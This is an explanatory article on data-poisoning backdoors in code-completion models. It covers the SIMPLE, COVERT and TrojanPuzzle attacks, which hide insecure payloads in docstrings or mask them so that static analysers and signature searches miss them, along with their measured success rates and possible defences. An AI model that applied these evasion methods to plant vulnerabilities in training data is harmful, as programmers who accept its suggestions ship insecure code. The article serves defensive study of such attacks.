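# Hiding insecure code from static analysis in poisoned training data for code models

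## How can training data make a code model suggest insecure code?

A code model is a language model trained on source code. Tools such as GitHub Copilot use code models to suggest how to continue a programmer's existing code, from the end of a line to a whole function. The companies that build these models gather much of their training data from public repositories. Anyone can publish there, so an attacker can plant chosen examples to change what the trained model does, which is called data poisoning. If the examples contain insecure code, the model may later suggest that code to programmers who have no connection with the attacker.

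Developers can scan training data and remove files with recognisable flaws before training a model. Researchers have therefore put a good deal of work into planting insecure code that scanners miss, and into building better scanners. Both efforts depend on the mismatch between what a code model learns from a file and what a scanner detects in it.

### How a code model learns to continue code

Software first splits a file into tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the file. To produce a suggestion, the tool picks a probable token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

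This training procedure does not separate good code from bad. A model that has seen `import numpy as np` thousands of times will complete it with near certainty, and it learns common security mistakes the same way.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers usually start from an existing one and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset). *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used a typical example, Salesforce's CodeGen models. Salesforce trained the first models mostly on ordinary text, trained those further on six programming languages, and fine-tuned the result on Python code from GitHub. Public repositories are useful for fine-tuning because they contain an enormous amount of code that working programmers wrote in real situations.

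Repositories used as training data receive little vetting. Developers often select them by their GitHub stars, a count of users who have marked a project as a favourite. Any user can star any project, and 600 stars were enough to put a repository among the 5,000 most popular Python projects in the archive examined in *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020). The owner of a selected repository can also add any files they like.

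### How planted files create a backdoor

Suppose a kitchen library has a function `boil_egg` that takes a number of minutes. Most public code that calls it passes 7, but an attacker publishes some files that pass 70. A model fine-tuned on the mixture learns both values as possible continuations of `boil_egg(minutes=`, and with enough planted examples it suggests 70. Elsewhere the model behaves as before, because the planted files contain nothing else unusual.

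The 70 is the payload, the code that the attacker wants the model to suggest. In a real attack it would be insecure. A backdoor is a planted behaviour like this one that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Many backdoors depend on an odd word or phrase that the attacker adds to the input, but *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024) also counts something already in the input as a trigger. Attacks on code suggestion need that wider definition because the attacker cannot edit the victim's file. The trigger has to be something that programmers write anyway, called a trigger context, such as code that chooses an encryption setting or renders a web page.

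This also explains why a few files can be enough. The planted examples only have to outweigh the other examples of the same situation, and the training data may contain few of those.

In the usual threat model, the attacker can add files to public repositories that end up in the training data, but has no access to the training process, the finished model or the victim's prompts. The attacker also does not need to know how the model works internally. Hussain and colleagues distinguish this from model manipulation, where the attacker changes the model's parameters directly.

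The attack makes a stronger assumption about the victim, which is that the programmer accepts suggestions with little checking. Aghakhani and colleagues support this with a user study by Perry and colleagues, in which participants with access to a code model wrote more security vulnerabilities than participants without one. That makes careless acceptance plausible. But Aghakhani and colleagues tested only what the model suggests and did not measure how often a planted suggestion would reach released software.

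### The first demonstration

In a paper presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, Schuster and colleagues built two autocompleters for Python and trained them on 2,800 popular repositories. One used GPT-2, an early language model with over 100 million parameters that takes raw text as input. The other, Pythia, takes a tree representation of the code and predicts only certain elements, such as the names of methods and settings.

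They chose three payloads that a programmer might accept without checking. One was ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks give identical output and reveal the message's structure. Another was SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections. The last was a low iteration count when deriving an encryption key from a password, which makes the password faster to guess. Each payload's basic poisoning set contained 800 files with the insecure choice, and some sets included more files to keep the model accurate on related code.

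The researchers then inserted the relevant security decision into 1,500 test files and recorded how often the payload was the model's top suggestion.

| Model | Payload | Top suggestion, clean model | Top suggestion, poisoned model | Average probability of payload, clean to poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB mode | 0% | 100% | 7.8% to 88.2% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 21.4% to 60.9% |
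| GPT-2 | Low iteration count | 0.6% | 77.4% | 8.0% to 24.5% |
| Pythia | ECB mode | 0% | 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 0% | 39.5% | 0% to 36.9% |

In the iteration-count row, the poisoned model gave the payload an average probability of only about a quarter but still ranked it first in more than three quarters of the files. To rank first, a payload only needs a higher probability than each alternative. The ECB attack failed by the measure of Pythia's top suggestion, but ECB appeared among the model's first five suggestions in 91.8% of cases, up from 72.8% before the attack.

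Users would not have noticed the poisoning in ordinary use. The poisoned GPT-2 models included the right completion among their first five suggestions 92.6% to 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to confine the effect to one victim by tying the payload to text characteristic of a particular repository. Data poisoning only partly achieved this. GPT-2 ranked ECB first in 49.5% of cases in the targeted repositories and 22% of cases elsewhere.

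These numbers come from a task that was fairly easy for the attacker. For the encryption and protocol payloads, the test system narrowed the candidates to settings that exist in the relevant library, so the model chose from a short list. The payload was also a single value. Later code models write whole statements and functions, and a payload of several tokens gives the model more chances to deviate from it.

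### SIMPLE, and how to count a success

Aghakhani and colleagues adapted the attack to that harder setting and named it SIMPLE. The attacker takes real files that handle some task securely and replaces the secure code with an insecure payload, without hiding it. A model trained on these files, where the payload follows the task, learns to associate the two.

They tested four tasks, each matched to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of software flaw types. The tasks were rendering a web page from a template (CWE-79, cross-site scripting), sending a user a requested file (CWE-22, path traversal), loading structured data (CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data) and querying a database (CWE-89, SQL injection). For each task they fine-tuned a CodeGen model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 were planted, a poisoning rate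 (the share of planted files) of 0.2%.

The researchers measured success by attack@k, the share of test prompts for which at least one of the model's first k suggestions contains the payload. Each task had 40 test prompts, which were real files cut off just before the security-relevant code. The model generated 50 suggestions per prompt at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how random its choices are, and the researchers reported the highest rate among the three.

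Because one hit is enough, attack@k climbs quickly with k. If each suggestion independently has probability p of containing the payload, the chance of at least one hit in k suggestions is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 5%, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so attack@10 is about 40%. For the same model, attack@50 is about 92% and attack@1 is 5%, so a model with a reported attack@10 of 40% can still give harmless suggestions 95% of the time.

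Across the four tasks and three rounds of fine-tuning, SIMPLE averaged 41.88% on attack@10 and 56.88% on attack@50. If every suggestion on every prompt had the same independent chance of being insecure, an attack@10 of 41.88% would imply an attack@50 of about 93%. The shortfall suggests that the attack succeeds often on some prompts and almost never on others, so the worked example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't describe a real model well.

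Some of the successes would have happened without any attack. Before fine-tuning, the model already produced the relevant flaw at k = 10 for 12.5% of the path-traversal prompts, 2.5% of the database prompts, and none of the prompts in the other two tasks. The average is 3.75%, so the planted files account for most of the 41.88% success rate. Reporting the best of three temperatures slightly overstates the attack's success, since an attacker doesn't set the victim's temperature. But attack@k can understate the harm, because it counts only the exact payload and excludes any other insecure code the model may write.

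Adding clean data is a weak way to dilute poisoned data. When Aghakhani and colleagues kept the same 160 files and doubled the fine-tuning set, the poisoning rate halved to 0.1%, but SIMPLE's average attack@10 fell only to 36.25%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a far larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the number of planted documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant. Their smaller fine-tuning experiments showed the same. They studied language models in general rather than code suggestion, but the implication applies to code models too.

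### How static analysis reads code

An obvious weakness of SIMPLE is that anyone can find the insecure code in the training file. The standard tool for this is static analysis, which examines code for flaws without running it.

The crudest way to look for insecure code is to search the text for a suspicious function name. Semgrep's *Stop grepping code* (2020), an introduction to an open-source static analyser, notes that a text search can miss a call that runs over two lines, and that it also reports the name when it appears in a comment or log message, where nothing is called. Static analysers avoid these errors by working on the structure of the program.

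The analyser first parses the file, splitting it into tokens defined by the programming language's grammar and arranging them into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents the code's grammatical structure. Löwis and Brandl show in *ast*, the manual for Python's tree-handling module, that `x = 1` becomes an assignment node with two parts, the name `x` and the constant `1`.

Semgrep then searches the syntax tree for patterns described by rules, such as a call to a certain function with a certain argument. It parses each rule with the same parser as the source code and looks for places where the two trees match, so line breaks and spacing don't matter. A rule can also contain placeholders, so that it matches a call whatever the variables are named.

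An analyser can also use constant propagation, which replaces a variable with its known value. If a program stores 2 in `x` and then prints `x`, a rule that looks for code printing the number 2 will match. The Semgrep documentation gives a similar example.

Many flaws depend on where data comes from, which can't be determined from a single line. Taint analysis follows untrusted data from a source, such as a web form, to a sink, which is a function that is dangerous if such data reaches it. The analyser raises no alarm if the data first passes through a sanitizer, which is code that cleans it. Tools differ in how far they follow data. Semgrep's free edition follows it only within one file, while the commercial product follows it across files.

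Any of these steps can produce a false positive (a warning about code that the rule was not meant to catch) or a false negative (a flaw that goes unreported). An analyser can detect only the flaws that its rules describe.

The method works as intended on the web-page task. Flask, a Python framework for web applications, has a rendering function that by default neutralises any HTML in user input. Calling the underlying template library, Jinja2, directly can skip that protection. Semgrep has a public rule for this mistake, *direct-use-of-jinja2*. Two of its four patterns match direct calls to the library, and the other two match a template that is created at one point in the file and rendered further down. The rule's stated confidence is low because direct use of the library is sometimes legitimate.

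Aghakhani and colleagues ran the published rule over the files that SIMPLE planted for this task, and it found every one. Filtering on this payload would also have removed almost no clean data, because the insecure call appeared only seven times in the 18,310 public repositories they had collected. However, this test covers only one rule and one payload, and such a filter works only where someone has already written a suitable rule.

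### Why comments drop out of the analysis

Static analysers look for flaws in what a program does, and comments do nothing. Here is a harmless function that contains the same text in two places where Python will not execute it:

```python
def bill(price):
    """total = price * 2"""
    # total = price * 2
    return price * 3
```

The line between triple quotes is a docstring, a block of text that documents the code. The line that starts with `#` is a comment. Slightly simplified, the tree looks like this:

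```
Function "bill"
    Text constant: "total = price * 2"
    Return
        Multiply
            Name: price
            Constant: 3
```

The tree doesn't contain the comment, because Python's syntax ignores comments, according to the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis*. The docstring is in the tree, but as a single piece of text with no multiplication inside it. A rule that looks for multiplication by 2 therefore finds nothing in this file. A signature search, which scans the whole file for a known string of characters, finds `price * 2` twice.

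A scanner that protects running programs is right to ignore comments, since a warning about one would be a false alarm. But a code model trained on raw text learns to predict comments and docstrings like any other tokens. Of the two autocompleters that Schuster and colleagues had earlier studied, GPT-2 was trained on the full text, while Pythia was trained on syntax trees that left out comments. The COVERT attack exploits the difference between scanners and models trained on raw text by placing its payload in comments and docstrings.

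A defender who parses the code can still check its docstrings. Python's `ast` module has a function that returns a docstring's text, as Löwis and Brandl document, and the defender could run a second round of analysis on that text.

### Where a defender can check

An insecure suggestion must get past four points before it does harm, and the defender has different evidence available at each one.

The training data is the earliest place to catch insecure code. Filtering it protects everyone who later uses the model, and the filter can combine static analysis with searches for signatures or suspiciously similar files. Aghakhani and colleagues concede that a defender who knew the trigger or the payload could find the planted files with simple text searches. But defenders ordinarily know neither, so they have to look for anything insecure in a very large collection of files.

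After training, the defender can look for signs of a backdoor in the model's internal activity, or try to repair the model by training it further on clean files. The defender can check for a backdoor this way even if nobody has recognised the payload in the data. Repairing the model requires files the defender can trust, but the original problem was that nobody had vetted the files.

The payload can also be caught in the suggested code, where it must appear as working code to do any damage, wherever it sat in the training file. Static analysers already run at this point. Semgrep scans the current file in the programmer's editor within a few seconds, and scans again when the programmer commits the code or proposes to merge it. Aghakhani and colleagues leave such scanning out of their discussion of defences because an attacker could plant behaviour that is unwelcome without being insecure.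 For example, a cloud company might teach a model to prefer its own libraries to a rival's, which a security scanner would not flag. This argument is fair for poisoning in general, but it carries much less weight when the payload is a vulnerability, as it was in all four of their tests.

The last check is the programmer's own review, and attackers can choose payloads that are likely to pass it. Schuster and colleagues picked SSLv3 partly for its name. In Python's library, the insecure setting was called `PROTOCOL_SSLv3`, while the usual and acceptable one was `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, which selects the newer TLS protocol despite its name. A reviewer who knows that higher version numbers tend to be safer could easily approve the insecure setting.

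## Can a model learn insecure code from comments and docstrings?

COVERT, which Aghakhani and colleagues first posted in 2023, uses the same poisoned examples as SIMPLE but places them in docstrings, where a static analyser finds no code to flag. The idea applies to any language with multi-line comments. Researchers still use COVERT as a test case. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a study of how to trace backdoored suggestions to their origin, recreated it with the same triggers and payloads as SIMPLE.

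### How a comment can teach a model to write code

For a file with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training minimises the loss

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the next token after reading the ones before it. Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the full sum, with no exception for comments. A token in a docstring therefore changes the model's parameters in the same way as a token in working code.

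In the kitchen example, the attacker could put a whole breakfast program in a docstring, including the line `boil_egg(minutes=70)`. During training, the model lowers its loss by predicting 70 at that point, and it uses the same parameters to make suggestions when a programmer types `boil_egg(minutes=` in working code. The rest of the program also matters because the model has to learn to produce the payload in a particular context.

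A model trained on insecure code in comments and docstrings may not reproduce it in working code. It could learn to write the insecure version only in docstrings and the secure version everywhere else, since the opening quotation marks are part of its input. However, ordinary repositories give it little reason to learn that distinction, because programmers often disable working code by commenting it out. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found commented-out code in 84.62% of 6,403 popular Python repositories and in 13.09% of their files.

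Huang and colleagues also found this carry-over in two commercial assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. When they inserted defective commented-out code near the place where the assistant was to continue a file, the assistants wrote more defective code than they did with no such comment or with a random piece of commented-out code. Telling the assistants to ignore the defective comment reduced the defects by at most 21.84%. The comments were in the prompt, not the training data, so the experiment doesn't test poisoning, but it shows that models use commented-out code as a pattern for working code.

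### The experiment

Aghakhani and colleagues tested SIMPLE, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle (which withholds part of the payload) under the same conditions. They started with 18,310 mostly Python repositories and removed duplicates, which left 614,901 files. They divided the repositories into three groups. The first, with 40% of the data, supplied the files they poisoned and those they used as test prompts. The second, also 40%, supplied clean files for fine-tuning. They used the remaining 20% to measure how well the models predicted ordinary code.

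The 160 planted files in each fine-tuning set of 80,000 came from only ten original files, each copied 16 times. The researchers did this because TrojanPuzzle needs many versions of each file and they wanted equal numbers for all the attacks. They note that a real attacker might do better with more originals, so the results may underestimate SIMPLE and COVERT.

The researchers fine-tuned the model for three epochs, or passes through the data, and tested it after each one on 40 unseen prompts per CWE type. An average over four types and three epochs therefore includes 480 results from only 160 different prompts.

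### COVERT did as well as SIMPLE

On the model with 350 million parameters, COVERT averaged 41.25% on attack@10 (198 successes) and SIMPLE averaged 41.88% (201 successes). With 50 suggestions per prompt, the figures were 54.58% and 56.88%. Moving the payload out of working code therefore only slightly reduced the attack's success rate in this experiment, although COVERT did much worse in another team's later rerun.

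| Model and fine-tuning set | SIMPLE, attack@10 | COVERT, attack@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 41.88% | 41.25% |
| 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 36.25% | 34.79% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files | 35.42% | 34.58% |

The averages combine very different tasks. On path traversal, COVERT reached 80% at its best epoch, while the web-page task was the hardest for every attack. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the model was with each payload. In the repositories they collected, the web-page payload appeared seven times, the payload for loading structured data 87 times and the path-traversal payload 504 times. If CodeGen's original training data had similar proportions, the planted files had to teach the model a nearly new pattern for the web-page task but only reinforce an existing one for the other two. This explanation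 is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and three counts are too few to confirm it.

### Larger models, more clean data and longer training

COVERT's average success rate was about seven percentage points lower on the larger model, which has nearly eight times as many parameters. Most of that difference appeared late in training. On the larger model, COVERT succeeded on 44.38% of prompts after one epoch, about the same as on the smaller model, and on 28.13% after three epochs.

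Doubling the fine-tuning set with clean files lowered COVERT's score by about six and a half points. For path traversal, the researchers tripled the original set to 240,000 files, and COVERT's best attack@10 was still 80%. They point out that large language models are known to memorise rare items in their training data. Souly and colleagues later saw signs that a backdoor requires a minimum number of planted documents. In their main experiments, 250 planted documents reliably created a backdoor at every model size, while 100 did not.

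Longer training weakened the attack. This surprised Aghakhani and colleagues because earlier work on image classifiers had found that models fit poisoned data more closely as training continues. COVERT's attack@10 on the smaller model had fallen to 36.25% after the third epoch. In a longer run on path traversal, it fell from 77.5% after two epochs to 50% after ten. SIMPLE's score fell by the same amount, from 72.5% to 45%, so the docstrings cannot be the reason. Perhaps the model began to memorise the ten repeated files word for word instead of learning the general pattern, but nobody tested this.

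Extra epochs are not a reliable defence. Half of the prompts still produced the payload after ten epochs, and developers have other reasons to stop training early. The poisoned files were also in the data on every pass. Souly and colleagues avoided this confound by continuing training on clean data alone, and found that this also weakened a backdoor only slowly.

### Effects on ordinary coding

A backdoor that damaged the model's general ability would be easy to notice. Aghakhani and colleagues first checked perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. After one epoch, the models poisoned with COVERT scored between 4.15 and 4.23 on 10,000 unseen Python files, compared with 4.21 for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

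They also used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems in which the model writes a function from its docstring description. The score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model had a pass@50 of 14.59%. After three epochs, the poisoned models' average across the attacks was almost unchanged at 14.63%, while the model fine-tuned on clean data reached 17.68%, solving around five more problems than the poisoned models.

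That gap is not a reliable warning sign, because the poisoned models did better than the clean one in other comparisons. With a single attempt per problem, they scored slightly higher, at 5.29% against 4.5%. At 2.7 billion parameters, the models poisoned by COVERT had a pass@50 of 34.30%, against 31.71% for the clean one. A developer also has no clean version of the model to compare with, so a difference of this size would look like ordinary variation between training runs.

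### Searching the comments

COVERT leaves the payload in the file verbatim, so a signature search finds it as easily as it finds SIMPLE's. Semgrep can already run such a search, because its generic and text-pattern modes both match comments.

Such a search would remove little data. The three payloads that Aghakhani and colleagues counted appeared 598 times in total, so deleting every file that contained one would remove less than 0.1% of their collection. It is harder to know which strings to search for. A list of every known insecure call would avoid that problem, but it would also match a lot of harmless text. Some calls are dangerous only with untrusted input, and a docstring that warns against an insecure call contains the same string as one that recommends it, so the search would also delete useful security advice.

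A more precise method is to turn comments back into code and run a static analyser on the result. Huang and colleagues did this with CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, to count defects. The method doesn't require knowing the payload in advance, but the analyser must have a rule that covers the flaw. Restoring commented-out code also often produces a file that no longer parses, and Huang and colleagues had to drop those files. Their count covers 16,269 of the 132,886 files that contained commented-out code. COVERT's docstrings should be easier to check than most commented-out code, because each one holds an entire file that can be parsed separately.

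The method would also flag many files that no attacker had touched. Of the files that Huang and colleagues could analyse, 18.58% had a defect in their commented-out code. CodeQL's findings include untidy or unreliable code as well as vulnerabilities, so a filter restricted to security rules would remove fewer files.

### Removing the comments

A crude defence is to delete every comment and docstring before training. This stops COVERT whatever the payload is, so the defender doesn't have to recognise it. But it also removes a large amount of text that links code to ordinary language. In *Code Needs Comments*, Song, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that comments made up about 22% of the non-space characters in a large public collection of Python code. A programmer who writes "sort the guests by age" and waits for a suggestion depends on what the model learned from such text.

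Song and colleagues measured the loss directly. They further trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a general language model, on this Python collection, once with its comments and once without them.

| Training data | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.25% | 23.73% |
| Python without comments | 16.46% | 34.22% |
| Python with original comments | 17.07% | 39.06% |
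| Python with extra generated comments | 23.17% | 38.84% |

Removing comments lowered the single-attempt score by 0.6 points, or one problem out of 164, and the ten-attempt score by nearly five points, or about eight problems. Each run used the same number of training tokens, so the model without comments was trained on more code and still did worse. The increase to 23.17% from extra comments is harder to interpret, because another model wrote them and training on them may have transferred some of that model's skill.

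Removing comments from training data seems to hurt a model more when its task depends on reading descriptions. Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, fine-tuned two models to correct faulty Java methods, with and without comments in the training data. When the test methods had comments, DeepSeek-Coder reproduced the exact correction for 12.77% of them if it had trained with comments and 7.90% if it had not. For the smaller CodeT5+, the figures were 9.80% and 3.73%. When the test methods had no comments, training with comments lowered each model's score by about half a percentage point.

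These differences probably exaggerate the value of real comments. The experiment's comments were written by a language model that had seen the corrected code, so they could hint at the answer. Real comments are often missing, out of date or useless. Still, both versions of each model received the same hints at test time, and the version trained without comments made much less use of them.

Results on other tasks are mixed. *Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025) reports that comments in the fine-tuning data helped most models but made some worse. *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical Inference Performance?* (2024) found that models trained on code without comments kept much of their accuracy on a test of logical deduction. A developer who only wants a tool to finish half-written lines could probably remove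 comments from the training data without losing much, but the loss would be harder to accept for a tool that turns instructions into functions.

A less drastic option is to filter files by the share of their text that is comments and docstrings. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, removed files where that share was below 1% or above 80%. This reduced their Python data from 75.6 to 65.6 gigabytes and changed coding scores only slightly, mostly for the better. They designed the filter to improve quality and did not test it on poisoned files, and the 80% limit still admits files that are mostly comments.

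A developer could also keep the comments in the files but leave their tokens out of the training loss. The model would still learn to predict code from the comments that precede it, but it would not be trained to predict the comments themselves. In principle, this would stop the model from learning the insecure code that COVERT places in docstrings, while keeping most of the benefit of comments. Aghakhani and colleagues did not try it, so how well it would work is unknown.

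## Can a model suggest code it never saw whole in training?

TrojanPuzzle leaves the same part of the payload out of every planted file. Like COVERT, it puts the planted text in docstrings, but it teaches the model a rule for copying a word instead of teaching it a fixed string. When the model makes a suggestion, it takes the missing part from the programmer's own code. Aghakhani and colleagues designed the attack to get past the signature search that defeats COVERT.

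### A copying rule in place of a fixed string

Suppose an attacker wants a model to suggest painting fences violet, but doesn't want the word "violet" in any planted file. One of the files could look like this:

```python
# Colour of the week: red
fence = build_fence(10)
paint(fence, "red")
```

A second file has "blue" in both the header and the last line, and a third has "green" in both. Later, a programmer whose file has "violet" in the header types `paint(fence, "`, and the model suggests `violet`. The planted files never contained that word, but the last line of each one repeated the colour in its header.

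The last line represents the payload. The header represents something programmers normally write in the same kind of file, such as an import statement, which names the library functions the file will use.

Training favours the rule because it lowers the loss. With three equally common colours, a model that doesn't use the header can do no better than give each colour a probability of 1/3, so its loss on that word is −log(1/3), or about 1.10 using natural logarithms. A model that copies the header's colour with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. With 100 colours, the loss without the header rises to about 4.61 and the loss with copying stays at about 0.11, so the rule reduces the loss by more when there are more colours.

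However, the model could also lower its loss by memorising separate pairs, such as a red header with red paint and a blue header with blue paint. It would then predict the planted files well but still fail on a violet header. The attack works only if the model learns something more general than the pairs.

### How a transformer copies a word

CodeGen, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, a neural network that uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. Each layer contains several attention heads. To help predict the next token, a head compares a vector q, computed at the current position, with a vector kᵢ for each token i it can draw on. It turns the results into weights

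aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ),

which are positive and add up to 1. The head then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. If nearly all the weight falls on "violet" in the header, the head passes on information about that word, and the model can raise its probability. The head's parameters determine where it looks, so the same head can fetch "red" from one file and "violet" from another.

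*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple circuit that copies in this way. Suppose a text contains "garden gate" and later "garden" again. A head in an early layer adds to each token some information about the token before it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed "garden" earlier, and makes "gate" more likely to come next. This works for any two words. When the researchers disabled induction heads in small models, the models made much less use of earlier text. The paper's evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

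Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, later ran a similar test on models with 7 billion to 11 billion parameters. They disabled the 50 strongest induction heads and gave the models short language tasks. Accuracy fell much more than it did after disabling 50 random heads, but only when arbitrary symbols replaced the usual names or labels. With ordinary words, the models could apparently rely on what they had memorised.

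The basic induction head is not quite enough for TrojanPuzzle because it relies on an earlier copy of the same preceding text. In the fence example, the colour follows `week:` in the header but `paint(fence, "` in the last line, so the model has to connect the two places by their roles in the file.

Large models can complete simple patterns with sequences they never saw whole in training. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ABA and ABB patterns built from randomly chosen tokens. Given two examples of a pattern, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time. Early attention heads represented each token by its role in the pattern, middle heads predicted the next role, and late heads retrieved the token that held that role.

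Some evidence also comes from text that resembles code. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a transformer trained to trace a variable's value through short programs with Python-like syntax. The model first guessed numbers at random, then relied on shortcuts such as favouring early assignments, and finally developed attention heads that carried the right value across lines.

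A payload also has to be exact, since a call to a function with a similar name would usually fail. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models have separate attention heads for copying individual tokens and for copying whole words by meaning. With the token-copying heads disabled, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. TrojanPuzzle presumably depends on the token-copying heads, although Aghakhani and colleagues examined only their models' suggestions, not their attention heads.

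### How many examples does the rule need?

Experiments on models trained from scratch suggest that a model memorises specific pairs when it sees only a few examples, and needs many to learn a general rule. Song, Xu and Zhong trained a small transformer on sequences in which one segment appeared twice. When the pool they drew from held fewer than 740 segments, the model did not learn to copy new ones within 20,000 training steps, though it could memorise a small pool.

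In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models on the ABA and ABB patterns. To test whether a model represented the rule itself, they altered its internal activity to swap one pattern for the other and counted how often its answer changed to match. The answer almost never changed to match after training on 200 different examples, but always did after training on 100,000. It also never did with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, but nearly always did with 500 or more.

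By these standards, the 160 planted files in TrojanPuzzle are too few. But CodeGen had already trained on a great deal of text and code, where names are often copied from earlier lines. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on a similar pattern task, and the pretrained version did better on unfamiliar symbols than the same network with random starting parameters. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on arithmetic became better at tracking which object was where, using essentially the same circuit as before. So CodeGen could probably copy already, and the planted files only had to teach it to copy from a certain line when it reaches a certain kind of code.

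Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that a simplified transformer with very large token vectors does not begin to learn to output a symbol that was absent from all its training data, even when it only has to repeat its input. TrojanPuzzle avoids this problem because the part missing from the planted text appears in ordinary code, so the model has already learned it as a token.

### What a search can still find

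A signature search for `paint(fence, "violet")` finds none of the planted files, and a search for "violet" finds only harmless ones. Turning docstrings back into code and running a static analyser on them can also fail, because many rules look for a particular function name. Aghakhani and colleagues chose which part of their web-page payload to leave out so that Semgrep's public rule would no longer match.

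The rest of the payload remains in the poisoned data, so a defender who knows the payload can search for `paint(fence, "` followed by anything, although this also matches every harmless file that paints a fence. The number of harmless files such a search matches depends on how distinctive the remaining text is, and Aghakhani and colleagues did not measure it. An attacker could leave out more of the payload, but the programmer's code would then have to supply every missing part.

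The 16 planted versions of each original file differ only in the random text that fills the gaps, so removing near-duplicates could catch them, though Aghakhani and colleagues argue that an attacker could make the versions less alike. The random text may also help a defender find the planted files. When it replaces part of a function's name in an import statement, the statement usually refers to something that doesn't exist in the library. A defender could compare the imports in docstrings with the library's real contents, but nobody seems to have tried this.

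Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* that deleting comments before training and scanning the finished suggestion both work here, as they do against COVERT.

### The attack succeeded about half as often as COVERT

Aghakhani and colleagues measured an average attack@10 of 20.42% for TrojanPuzzle (98 successes in 480 results) and 41.25% for COVERT on the model with 350 million parameters. The average attack@50 was 38.54% for TrojanPuzzle and 54.58% for COVERT. The relative gap was smaller with 50 suggestions than with 10, so for some prompts the model could produce the payload but gave it a low probability.

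TrojanPuzzle's average attack@10 was 18.54% on the model with 2.7 billion parameters. The two models changed differently during training, which the averages don't show (the figures for two epochs are calculated from the published averages and the figures for the other two epochs).

| Model | attack@10 after one epoch | After two epochs | After three epochs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 18.13% | 26.25% | 16.88% | 20.42% |
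| 2.7 billion parameters | 26.88% | 13.75% | 15.00% | 18.54% |

The larger model did better after a single pass through the data, but its success rate then fell by about half. It may have learned the rule faster and started to memorise the planted files sooner. However, each figure comes from 160 prompts and a single reported fine-tuning run per task, so some of the difference could be chance.

Diluting the planted files with more clean ones had almost no effect on TrojanPuzzle. With twice as many clean files, its average attack@10 on the smaller model was 20.0%, only two successes fewer, while COVERT's fell by about six and a half points. On path traversal, TrojanPuzzle's best attack@10 was 55% with either 80,000 or 240,000 files.

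With 50 suggestions per prompt (attack@50), TrojanPuzzle reached 77.5% on path traversal, close to the 80% that SIMPLE and COVERT each reached. It was less robust when the researchers aimed the attacks at one developer by adding an identifying line to the planted files and the test prompts. After three epochs, its attack@50 was 45%, compared with 70% for COVERT and 75% for SIMPLE. All the test prompts contained the identifying line, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the attacks would also have affected other developers.

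### Why the task is harder to learn

SIMPLE and COVERT show the model the same payload in every planted file. With TrojanPuzzle, the model has to learn the visible part of the payload, learn that the word filling the gap always appears in an earlier line, and then copy a word that never filled the gap in training. If it writes the visible part correctly but copies the wrong word, the attempt fails.

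Repeated training seems to undo some of this learning. In the longer run on path traversal, TrojanPuzzle's attack@10 fell by two thirds, from 52.5% after two epochs to 17.5% after ten, while SIMPLE and COVERT each lost a little over a third. We would expect this if the model gradually replaced the rule with memorised pairs, since a model that memorises a fixed payload can still produce it, but memorising "red" and "blue" doesn't help with "violet". However, Li and Webb found the opposite progression in some models trained on small vocabularies, which first solved the task by a shortcut and developed the general rule only after much longer training. Nobody has tested which process occurs in a model poisoned by TrojanPuzzle.

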